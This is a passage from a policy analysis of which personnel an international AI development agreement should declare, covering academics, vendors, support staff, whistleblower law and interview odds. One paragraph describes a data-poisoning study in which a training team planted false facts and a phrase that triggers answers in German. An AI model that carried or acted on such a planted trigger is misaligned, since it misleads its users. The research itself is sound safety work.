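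People who approve large compute use should also be on the list, although they may become harder to identify. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. If an agent decides which jobs to run, individual jobs may have no human approver. The rule should then cover whoever gave the agent its compute allowance or can increase it.

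The third addition is people who control access to unreleased models, meaning those who can copy a model's weights or let someone else use it without the normal limits. They matter because even a security administrator with no research experience could give a hidden project a tool that does the work of many engineers.

These people need different look-back periods. Someone who has directed agents keeps the judgement they gained from seeing which experiments failed, so it makes sense to track them after they leave. The administrator's importance mostly ends when their access ends, if inspectors can confirm from the logs that the administrator took no copy.

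Some existing roles may eventually come off the list. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. Negotiators could use ratings like these to drop roles whose tasks agents can do without expert help. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements and will soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An agreement should require the parties to review the list at least once a year and to keep a role on it if the evidence is unclear.

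### Where to declare the agents

Agents themselves belong in a declaration of systems or workloads, alongside chips and training runs. Including them in a headcount would make the total meaningless, because a developer can start a thousand copies in the morning and delete them by evening. The reasons for listing people also don't apply. Agents don't change employers as people do, although someone may copy their weights. Inspectors could question an agent, but its answers would prove little because the developer controls its training and instructions. Logs of its actions would be better evidence.

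A useful entry would give the model and version, the kind of research it does, the maximum number of copies that may run at once and the computing power they may use. It would also state whether the copies can start training runs, change training code or copy weights. Each entry should name the covered person who authorised the work, so that inspectors know whom to interview.

Keeping the two declarations separate could let a state hide undeclared engineers by giving them accounts labelled as agents. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the accounts with the chip logs. An agent needs computation to write code, so an account that produces a lot of code with almost no computation probably belongs to a human.

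## Should academic and open-source researchers be listed?

People outside frontier companies hold some of the relevant know-how. Some academics train large models, and others publish methods that companies later use at a much larger scale. Open-source developers maintain free software that many training runs depend on. Far more people only download finished models to use or adapt to a task. "AI researcher" could describe nearly all of these people, but few of them would be much help to a hidden project.

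### A university project above 10^24 FLOP

The clearest case for listing academics is Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues estimate in *Apertus* (2025) that pretraining the larger, 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), nearly seven times the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement.

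The usual approximation gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Swiss estimate is slightly higher because it includes smaller operations. The hardware figures are also consistent with the estimate. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, which implies about 3 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, or roughly a third of its top speed.

The report names 102 people, including 17 in the core team. It credits 12 with pretraining and 16 with infrastructure, all but one of them from CSCS. Their experience would be useful to a hidden project. They kept a run going on 2,048 to 4,096 chips for several months, and worked with suppliers to trace crashes to a fault in the Linux kernel, the core of the machines' operating system. While training the smaller model, they switched to less precise arithmetic, which made training 26 per cent faster,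 but after another 300 billion tokens the model's error rose substantially and they had to switch back.

University teams also change quickly. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version released about a year after the original. Only three of the 12 people credited with pretraining the original are named in the new report. Some of the other nine may still work at the same universities, but a project rule without a look-back period would have stopped covering them. Doctoral students are supposed to graduate and leave, so a look-back probably matters more for universities than for companies.

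For the update, the team trained the larger model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the same approximation. This is below the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models but about eight times its limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A list that counted only work on new models would miss this training.

Whether the Apertus team belongs on a list depends mainly on the compute threshold. At 10^24 FLOP it clearly does, but at 10^25 nobody on the project would qualify. A capability test would probably exclude them too, since *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness.

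### Open developers with small teams

Apertus, built with Swiss public money, is not the only academic model to pass 10^24 FLOP. The K2 team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, has also done so, and it credited only eight people with training and infrastructure on an earlier model.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, passed the threshold more narrowly. Its Trinity Large model has about 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on a quarter fewer tokens would have kept the model just under the threshold. According to The Decoder, Arcee used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days and spent roughly $20 million, about half the venture capital it had raised.

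The suggested citation on Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists 23 individuals and the teams of the companies Arcee, DatologyAI and Prime Intellect. One individual appears only as "Fern". A foreign government could use the citation to check some names on an official declaration, but it couldn't tell how many people the team names cover or who Fern is.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP therefore brings in some universities and start-ups, but the number of people is manageable. A state that declared everyone named on the Apertus report, including the advisers, would add only about a hundred people. A rule limited to pretraining and infrastructure staff would add fewer than 30.

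### Who else a definition might catch

A project-based definition would miss an academic whose published method a company later scales up, because the academic takes no part in the company's training run. A person-based definition might include that academic, and a rule based on research topic would do so. But nobody knows in advance which methods will work at scale. A state could list the inventor after a method succeeds, but by then the method would be public and the inventor's whereabouts would matter less.

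Open-source developers could end up on a list by accident. A rule that listed everyone with the right to change a covered project's training code might include volunteers who maintain a public software library it uses, since their changes reach the project whenever it downloads a new version. Wording as broad as Resolution 1441's "associated with" could have the same effect.

People who only use or adapt models are the easiest to exclude. Ibrahim reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. One person can download a model many times, but the figure still suggests that a list of users would quickly become useless. Typical adaptations are also far from frontier development. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* site describes a version for Ticino, in southern Switzerland, that handles in-house translation. Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus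 und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) reports on a framework for building open medical models from Apertus and others. The MIRI draft expressly permits this kind of specialised work. Further training an open model on thousands of chips is different, but a compute threshold would catch anyone doing that.

### Why ideas alone are a weak reason

The general argument for listing academics is that frontier development depends on public research. For example, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training models on human preferences, in 2023. Meta used it for Llama 3 the following year, and the Swiss Apertus team uses it too. Companies and academics also share software with each other. The Apertus team built its training code on Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA had released, and then published its modified version.

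Some academic work could directly help a project that is short of chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their changes to a model's design and training made it 30 to 40 per cent more efficient in tests at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. If several gains of that size could be combined and persisted in larger models, a hidden project could manage with a much smaller cluster.

A list of people can't stop anyone from using a published method, so the better reason to list some academics is that they know things they have not written down, either from running large models or from working inside companies. Moving between universities and companies is normal in this field. Geoffrey Hinton divided the decade to 2023 between the University of Toronto and Google, and Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University while working as a senior AI scientist at Meta. Universities also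 spread practical skill deliberately. Xu and colleagues hope that open models will help people develop the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers and researchers.

### Academic freedom and safety research

The simplest objection to a rule that covers academics for working in machine learning is that it would include too many people, making the few who matter hard to pick out. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, while the Apertus report credits 12 people with pretraining.

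Academic freedom is a harder objection to answer. It normally means researchers can choose their topics, teach and publish without political direction. Being listed can affect how people use these freedoms, even though it takes none of them away. A professor who knows that a pretraining project will put a doctoral student under years of monitoring may well suggest another subject. Foreign students would have more to fear, especially if their own governments could see the list. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers in other countries. A Swiss university might reasonably see such an interview as interference, even with a Swiss official in the room.

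Universities, unlike companies, mostly can't pay staff extra for the burdens of being listed. Some of the people they lose may therefore go to the companies that the agreement is meant to restrain.

Listing could also discourage safety research that needs large training runs. The Apertus team planted a small number of false documents in its training data to study data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model through its training data. Some contained invented facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each falsehood, and others were meant to teach the model to answer in German whenever it saw a certain phrase. The team wanted to know whether such behaviour would survive later training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that researchers have often been unable to study this because they could not carry out a complete training run.

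A rule covering everyone who contributed to pretraining data would probably have listed the people who conducted this experiment. They know a lot about how models go wrong, but preparing false documents would not teach them how to run a cluster. Limiting the list to people with authority over a training run, or a major part of one, would leave most of them out.

Finally, a register adds less when the work is already public. The Apertus team has published its members' names and roles along with its code and intermediate models, so an intelligence agency could quickly compile most of a list. It would not know where everyone went next, but when academics move into secret work, they tend to stop publishing, and others can notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become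 secret and wrote to tell Stalin.

This would work less well for young researchers, who often stop publishing when they join a company. It would be unreliable for people who have published only one paper, including many of those who do the practical work on a university model.

### Controlled and banned research

The MIRI draft goes beyond declaring people and restricts some research directly. Under Article VIII, restricted research includes training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. It also includes better AI chips, better ways of making them, and ways of training advanced models outside monitored facilities.

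An international Research Controls division, with a representative from each state, would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but states would have to monitor it and make it available for the division to review. States would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host or supervise it. The prohibition would extend to teaching and publishing, so a professor could break the rules by giving a lecture.

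The draft does not say which topics belong in which class, and the division could move the boundary later. The Apertus efficiency gain shows how hard it would be to draw that boundary. A saving of 30 to 40 per cent is useful, but few people would call it dramatic, so a division that judged each paper separately might approve four such gains. Multiplied together, they would make a given amount of computation go about three times as far, roughly matching the yearly improvement that led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research.

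Scher and colleagues acknowledge that legal precedents for such restrictions are disputed. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator works privately and has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

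They also cite a more encouraging case, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. A biologist would usually know before starting whether the guidelines ruled out an experiment, but AI researchers often can't tell how much a method will improve a model until they have tried it.

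The interviews and employment monitoring in Article IX would also reach researchers in "adjacent" areas, to whom these rules may not apply. A state could abuse the vagueness of "adjacent", but a cautious university might err in the other direction and report almost everyone. The research behind Apertus includes papers on low-precision arithmetic, training methods, memorisation and automatic language identification. Low-precision arithmetic is plainly close to a restricted topic. A nervous administrator might also report language identification, which sounds harmless, because it helps developers build better multilingual datasets.

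The parties could fix this by defining adjacent work as controlled research only. A state would already have to monitor that research, so it would know who was leading it. Researchers could check whether their topic was on the controlled list instead of guessing how an inspector would interpret "adjacent".

### The exclusion for fundamental research

American export controls take almost the opposite approach to open research. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require licences for sharing certain technology with foreigners, but section 734.8 excludes technology and software that researchers produce through fundamental research and intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community" and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security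 reasons.

The fundamental research exclusion in US export controls lets American universities employ foreign students in most laboratories without applying for a licence each time. A personnel list that followed the same principle would exempt the Apertus team, which published nearly everything it did.

The exclusion does not cover equipment, so a university still needs a licence to export a controlled chip even if the research is open. It also does not automatically cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. If the researchers decide to keep their results secret, the rules can apply to those results again. A sponsoring company may check a paper for its own confidential information before publication, but the exclusion lapses if the company can withhold the results themselves.

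There are two reasons not to copy this rule into an AI agreement. First, the rule excludes information, whereas a personnel list is mostly about skill. Someone who has published every result of a large training run still knows how to manage the next one, and may be better at it than anyone at a company that has never done one. Second, export rules exempt work because it will be public, but under the MIRI draft, publishing a banned method would itself be a violation.

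The distinction between open and secret work may still help in deciding which academics to include. A professor who develops a training method under a confidentiality agreement with a frontier company does much the same work as the company's staff, and outsiders can't learn about it by reading journals.

### Triggers that could work

An agreement could list academics and open-source developers when they meet a specific trigger, instead of deciding whether they count as frontier researchers. The strongest trigger is access to enough computing power to perform 10^24 FLOP within a few months. According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100 chips, which would need about two years to perform that many operations. The trigger would therefore exclude most university laboratories but include the people who ran Apertus.

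The trigger has to depend on how much computing a project may use, not on the size of the machine. The supercomputer used to train Apertus has 10,752 chips and also serves other scientific communities, and there is no reason to list climate scientists for having accounts on it. The supercomputing centre gave Apertus its computing time under a numbered grant, so officials could start with the largest grants and ask who has permission to submit the biggest jobs. If they asked only for the grant holder, they would often get a professor who has never worked on the training code. For start-ups like Arcee, officials would need to make a similar check through whoever supplies the chips.

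A joint appointment is a reason to check whether a professor works on a covered project, but it shouldn't be enough to list them. A professor with a company title may give only one talk a year, and one without a title may advise the pretraining team every week. The company should declare any professor who works on a covered project, as it would anyone else, and include the university post in the entry. When the university and the company are in different countries, both states could declare the person separately. Inspectors could then compare the entries and ask about any professor who appears in only one.

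A rule that lists anyone doing unpublished work for a covered project would cover academics whom a company pays as consultants or supports through a research grant. Universities usually keep copies of these contracts, which inspectors could check. The rule should require a real contribution to training, or a company could flood the list by having hundreds of academics sign confidentiality agreements before a seminar. It would still miss people who help in secret without a contract, and a researcher could avoid being listed by publishing the harmless half of a project and withholding the rest.

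Maintaining important training software is the least convincing trigger for listing, because a hidden project can copy the software and its full history without recruiting any maintainers. The PyTorch fault that disrupted GPT-4.5 does show how much one public library can matter, and experienced maintainers have seen problems from many users. But many maintainers work for large technology companies, which would already declare those who contribute to covered projects. Volunteers may use pseudonyms or live in countries outside the agreement, and a government that demanded their real names might drive them away from the project. If one maintainer seemed especially important, perhaps because covered projects kept asking for that person's help, inspectors could request an interview without listing every contributor.

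## How should managers, support staff, contractors and vendors be treated?

A frontier project also relies on people who don't do research, from the executives who allocate chips to the technicians who repair them. Many work for other companies, so contributor lists such as GPT-4's tend to omit them. Few of these people could train a model, but some would be among the first to see a violation. An agreement could list them by name, record only how many there are, or leave them out.

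### Title, employer or function

States could sort managers, support staff, contractors and vendors by job title, by employer, or by function, meaning what a person can do or see. Job title is the weakest test because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff", whether they lead a training run or joined last month.

A rule based on employer is easier to check, because inspectors can compare the list of personnel with the developer's payroll. But a list of everyone a developer employs would include its cooks and recruiters, and miss an engineer at a cloud company who keeps the training run going. A developer could also shorten its list by outsourcing the work.

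American export controls show what a functional test might look like. They require "US persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR, current as of August 2026), applies to people who authorise shipments of certain items, and to those who deliver or service the items. A vice-president who approves a shipment and a technician who repairs the equipment can therefore both need a licence, whatever their titles.

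The rule exempts administrative and clerical work, such as arranging a shipment or preparing financial documents. It also exempts anyone who only implements someone else's decision to approve a shipment. This exemption began as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) withheld the exemption where there was evidence that the clerk knew of a violation, but the current exemption does not include that condition.

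The same regulation is much stricter about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The clerical exemption does not apply to them, and "support" includes any job that a person knows may assist the weapons work, even financing or freight forwarding. This broad definition makes sense for a prohibition, because people can comply by refusing the work. It would be a poor basis for a list, because a state would have to find everyone whose job might help a project.

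The export rule also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries from needing a licence for these activities, unless a company from an embargoed country owns most of the employer. A freelancer could do a job legally for one client and need a licence to do the same job for another. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the exemption was meant to stop discrimination against Americans working for companies in allied countries. That concern is reasonable, and an AI list based on citizenship could create the same problem. But an engineer's know-how is the same whoever pays for it, so an AI agreement should not exempt people because of where their employer is based.

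A functional test for AI personnel needs to distinguish between what people can do and what they can see. Relatively few people can change a training run, copy a model's weights, move chips or alter the records that inspectors rely on, so a state could name them all. Far more people can see something useful to inspectors, and for most of them it would be enough for the state to report how many there are, as long as inspectors could still choose whom to interview.

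### Counting people without naming them

The Biological Weapons Convention has used staff counts for decades. Its parties exchange information each year to reduce suspicion, and Form A, part 2, covers research on defending against biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) calls for a separate form for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to this research. The state reports the total number of personnel, how many are military and civilian, and how many are scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff. It also lists the scientific disciplines represented and gives the approximate number of contractor staff.

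States don't have to give employees' names on the form, but some names reach other governments because the state must list the facility's publications from the past year with their authors. The forms are still in use, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* gives an annual deadline of 15 April. But the convention has no inspectors to check the numbers, and many states don't submit the forms.

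An AI agreement could adopt the categories but would need clearer rules for contractors. The Form A instructions count contractors as staff if they work full time for more than six months. A state could keep them out of the staff total by replacing them every five months, although they should still appear in the separate contractor estimate. Length of service may also be a poor measure of importance, because a specialist who spends three weeks fixing a computing cluster might matter more than a cleaner who has been there for years.

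Shared buildings are another difficulty. On Form A, states are asked to report only the part of a shared facility that does biological defence work. In a cloud data centre, the same technicians may look after machines for both a frontier developer and a supermarket chain, so the operator would have to count everyone who can enter the halls a covered project uses.

Counts would be much more useful if the operator also kept the names on site for inspectors to see. Suppose a data centre has 60 technicians, and five of them have worked in a hall that the state did not declare. The state's officials could easily avoid those five if they chose ten people for interviews, whereas inspectors choosing ten at random from the full roster would have about a 61 per cent chance of meeting at least one. That person might still lie. The operator might also have left all five off the roster, but inspectors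 could compare the roster with door records and shift schedules.

### Applying the test to each group

The table gives a rough judgement for each group, though people within a group can differ widely. "Count" means the state declares a number and the employer keeps the names available for inspectors.

| Group | Value as know-how holder | Value as witness | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who allocate compute | Low to moderate | High, but often unwilling | Name |
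| Technical managers | High if they direct the technical work | High | Name those who direct a covered run or assign its staff |
| Programme, finance and product staff | Low | Moderate | Count, but name whoever approves chip and power contracts |
| Security and systems administrators | Low to moderate | High | Name those who can copy weights or alter logs, count the rest |
| Data centre operators | Low for most technicians | High for hardware | Name site managers and staff who maintain monitoring devices, count the rest |
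| Cloud and chip vendors' engineers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Name those with sustained work on a covered project |
| Data and labelling suppliers | Low for labellers, high for some task designers | Low | Name the companies and the task designers, count labellers |
| Clerical staff | Very low | Usually low | Leave out |

### Executives and managers

An executive who divides chips between teams may be unable to fix a failing training run, but would almost certainly know about a large undeclared one, because it would take chips from other work. There are few such people, and many are public figures, so naming them reveals little. Unless they also have technical know-how, they don't need a long look-back period, though inspectors might want to question them for a year or two after they leave, in case a violation began while they were there.

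Executives can also take responsibility for the list itself. A draft American law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would require independent auditors to assess whether a large developer has given senior staff the power to ensure that its employees and contractors comply. An AI agreement could similarly require a named executive to sign the staff declaration, which would make it harder for the company to claim that it had overlooked a vendor's on-site team.

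Technical managers are harder to classify. Some still decide how a model is trained, while others mostly hire people and write performance reviews. The second kind may have little recent know-how, but they know who can do what and would notice if a declaration left out an important engineer. Naming them makes sense if they can assign people to a covered run, although their look-back period could be shorter.

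### Finance, security and data centre staff

Finance staff could help expose a hidden site because somebody has to pay for it. Electricity for 10,000 chips would cost about $10 million a year if each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They note that the organisation could forge the documents, but this is harder when staff can report the forgery. They also suggest checking whether the spending is plausible. For example, inspectors might doubt a major AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

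In an ordinary company, the person who approves chip and power contracts is worth naming, though this would work less well for a government project that hid its costs in a defence budget. Programme managers, who coordinate schedules and deliveries, may also notice chips going to an unfamiliar address. Product staff might hear about an undeclared model if the company planned to sell it, but probably not if it was for secret use.

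Systems administrators matter partly because inspectors would rely on logs. Someone who can change those logs could make a prohibited run look like routine work without knowing how to train a model. The state should name the administrators who can change logs and those who can copy unreleased weights. It need only count guards and ordinary computer support staff, although a guard may be able to tell inspectors who enters a building at night.

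Most data centre technicians also need only to be counted, except those who install or maintain monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues note that a state trying to defeat monitoring built into the chips might need people to find weaknesses in the hardware or physically tamper with it. More people would then know about the violation, and inspectors would have a specific group to question.

Construction workers often leave before any AI training starts, so a count of current staff would miss them, though they could know about a room that is missing from the official plans. The operator could declare the companies that built the site instead of naming every electrician. Very few companies may be able to build an unusual site. Baker and colleagues give the example that a state hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater data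 centres.

### Vendors and data suppliers

A chip vendor's support engineers may have seen more kinds of hardware failure than anyone at a single developer, because they help many customers. Engineers at cloud companies gain similar experience. This experience would help a hidden project run a large cluster, but a rule that covered only developers' employees would leave these engineers out.

The state should name vendor engineers who have credentials on a covered project's cluster, or who spend more than perhaps 30 working days a year on the project. A salesperson who attends one planning meeting would not qualify. Vendors may also be good witnesses, because they can learn a cluster's size and location from requests for spare parts or technical help. Baker and colleagues suggest using statements and documents from data centre suppliers to look for hidden sites, since data centres need many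 specialised components besides chips.

People who label data usually see one small task at a time, often without knowing which company will use the results. They would be of little use to a hidden project and could rarely recognise a violation, so a state could declare just the supplier companies and an approximate number of workers. But some suppliers also design tasks and grading programs for reinforcement learning. Anyone who does this regularly for a covered project has much the same know-how as the developer's post-training staff and belongs on the named list.

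Clerical staff can stay off the list, as the American export rule would suggest. An assistant may overhear something important, but nobody can know that in advance. Inspectors should still be able to interview an assistant if they later have reason to.

### Protecting people who are not on the list

Whistleblower laws don't depend on a list, but California's SB 53 still defines "covered employee" narrowly, as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw, current as of January 2026). These incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or damage, and loss of control that causes injury or death.

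This is a functional test, but it depends on a person's responsibilities, not on what they can see. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster might not, even after seeing a prohibited run. The definition does not mention contractors. The law firm Paul Hastings notes in *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* that the law's whistleblower protections extend only to covered employees. Other workers would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that most such state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

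The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of how much responsibility they have for safety. Its definition of "employer" includes contractors and subcontractors, so an agency that supplies data centre technicians could not legally punish one for making a protected report. The bill would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if no law has been broken.

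The bill still has gaps for vendors' staff. It protects workers who report to government agencies, the Attorney General, Congress or certain people at their own employer. It might not protect a cloud engineer who warns the AI developer's safety team, because the developer is only a customer of the engineer's employer. It also doesn't mention international inspectors. An agreement would need to protect reports to developers and inspectors, and require other countries to adopt similar protection, since many suppliers' staff work abroad.

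None of these federal proposals had become law by August 2026. Bill Sponsor's page on the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) showed no action in the year after the bill was introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already includes independent contractors.

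The draft Great American AI Act uses the same definition of who is covered. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a text for comment before formal introduction. In July, its sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill was in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could put parts of SB 53 in doubt.

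### A cloud engineer in another country

Suppose a French developer rents 8,000 chips in a Norwegian data centre from an American cloud company. The cloud company employs an engineer, an Indian citizen living in Norway, who keeps the chips connected and restarts failed jobs. The engineer can see how many chips are running and for how long, but can't read the training code.

A list of the French developer's employees would miss this engineer, while a list of everyone at the cloud company would add many people who have nothing to do with AI training. The engineer's job title, "site reliability engineer", is too common across the technology industry to be a useful criterion. A functional test gives a clearer answer, because the engineer has credentials on the cluster and helps keep a covered run going. It is harder to decide which state should declare the engineer.

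| Rule | State that declares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | France | The developer may not know the engineer's name |
| Place of work | Norway | It misses engineers who work remotely from other countries |
| Employer's home | United States | The cloud company may not know what its customer is training |
| Citizenship | India | India may know nothing about the job |

Form A would not settle the matter, because it covers facilities on a state's territory "or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". Norway would have to report the data centre because it is on Norwegian territory, and the United States might also have to report it if it has jurisdiction over the cloud company. France might have no duty to report, even though the project is French.

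It would be better for an AI agreement to give France the main duty, because France has to declare the training run and can require the developer to write a staff list into the rental contract. The draft Great American AI Act has a useful test for whose project it is. It defines a developer as whoever sets the training objectives and performs or directs the training, which here means the French company, regardless of who owns the chips.

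Norway could then confirm that the engineer had access to the site, and the United States could confirm the employer. If the cloud company did not want to give its customer the names, it could send the entry to inspectors through the American government, with a project number matching the French declaration. The contract should also require the cloud company to make its staff available for interviews. The draft American law gives auditors access to a developer's personnel, but a developer can't order another company's engineers to attend.

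If France had not joined the agreement, the duty would have to pass to the United States or Norway, or nobody would declare the engineer. The cloud company could not avoid this by saying that it never looks at customers' code. 8,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in under four days. A customer that rented them for a month could easily be running a covered project, and the company could ask whether it was before assigning staff to help.

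The arrangement becomes weaker when the engineer leaves. France could report the engineer's last day and next employer, but if the engineer took a job at a bank in Singapore, France would have no authority over the engineer or the bank. If Singapore was a party to the agreement, it could take over the entry for the rest of the look-back period. Otherwise, the other states would have to rely on what the engineer, former colleagues or intelligence agencies told them.

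## How long can the list grow before it stops being useful?

Universities, vendors and people who direct AI agents would each add a modest number of names to a list built around engineering roles. Together they could make it much longer, and inspectors have limited time to spend on it. Each extra name lowers the risk of leaving out someone important, but it also makes the important people harder to find. How long the list can usefully be depends a good deal on how many people have the relevant skills, and estimates range from under 150 to tens of millions.

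### From 150 people to tens of millions

The lowest estimate comes from David Luan, who was running Amazon's artificial general intelligence research lab in August 2025 and had earlier led teams at OpenAI and Google. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath (2025) asked Luan how many people know how to train a frontier model. Luan replied that probably fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with "a giant dollar amount of compute". Luan said about 500 more would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of the first group, and put the total at less than 1,000.

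This was an off-the-cuff answer, and inspectors can't check whom an executive would trust. But Luan gave a reason the number might stay small. Programmers can build separate features of a word processor independently, but a choice in pretraining affects reinforcement learning and the speed of the finished model, so large teams soon become unwieldy. The people in the group may change faster than its size. Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A list of the right 150 people in 2026 could miss some of the most important ones by 2030.

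Scher and colleagues write that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. The only source they cite is Luan's interview, so their estimate doesn't independently support the lower figure.

Their next estimate is about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. They added up the names published with six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail. Google's Gemini 1.5 accounts for more than 40 per cent of the names, so the estimate depends heavily on how many people Google chooses to credit.

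The estimate for the whole industry is probably too low by now. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The same article puts its headcount at roughly 940 at the end of 2024, and The Information reports that it had 85 employees at the start of 2023. These totals include lawyers and sales staff, but if even a third of Anthropic's present employees do technical work, the company alone accounts for more than a third of the industry estimate. A rule covering everyone a developer employs would have made Anthropic's part of the list more than 60 times as long in under four years.

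The estimates for wider groups are even rougher. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. That count would include many students and people working on unrelated topics, and would miss engineers who keep training runs going but never write papers. They also estimate that relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, based on the headcounts of ten firms, which total 896,000. More than half of those people work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products, and there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. The widest group, people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI, is estimated at between several million and tens of millions, based partly on the 8 million people who used Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in April 2025.

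Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would restrict. Inspectors might cope with a list of a few thousand people, but would struggle with one of tens of thousands.

### Why contributor counts disagree

Contributor lists look like firmer evidence because anyone can count the names. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three developers, leaving out external collaborators and separating "core" contributors from the rest.

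| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 42% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

Google and OpenAI probably mean different things by "core", since that explains these figures better than Google needing eight times as many core people. An agreement that borrowed "core contributor" from developers' own lists would cover 712 people at Google and 85 at OpenAI for broadly similar work, and OpenAI could shorten its list further by crediting fewer people next time.

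Even the totals are uncertain. Scher and colleagues count 559 authors for Llama 3, 30 more than Baker and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams treated outside collaborators differently. If two groups of researchers can get different totals from the same project's published credits, a state could plausibly defend leaving 30 people off a declaration.

### The chance of meeting someone who knows

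The length of a list matters most when inspectors choose whom to interview at random. Suppose the list has N names, k of those people know about a violation, and inspectors interview n people. Each informed person has a chance of n/N of being among the interviewees, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of being missed. The chance that inspectors meet at least one informed person is then roughly:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

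Meeting an informed person achieves nothing if that person says nothing. If each informed interviewee has a probability r of revealing the violation, the chance that inspectors learn of it is roughly:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^k

The table uses 20 informed people, 100 interviews and a one-in-ten chance that an informed interviewee reveals the violation.

| Names on the list | Chance of meeting an informed person | Chance that one reveals the violation | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
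|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 33% | 70 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 4% | 700 |
| 70,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 9,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 139,000 |

Inspectors who conduct 100 interviews have a better than even chance of meeting someone who knows about the violation if the list has fewer than about 2,900 names. To have the same chance of being told about it, they need a list of fewer than about 300.

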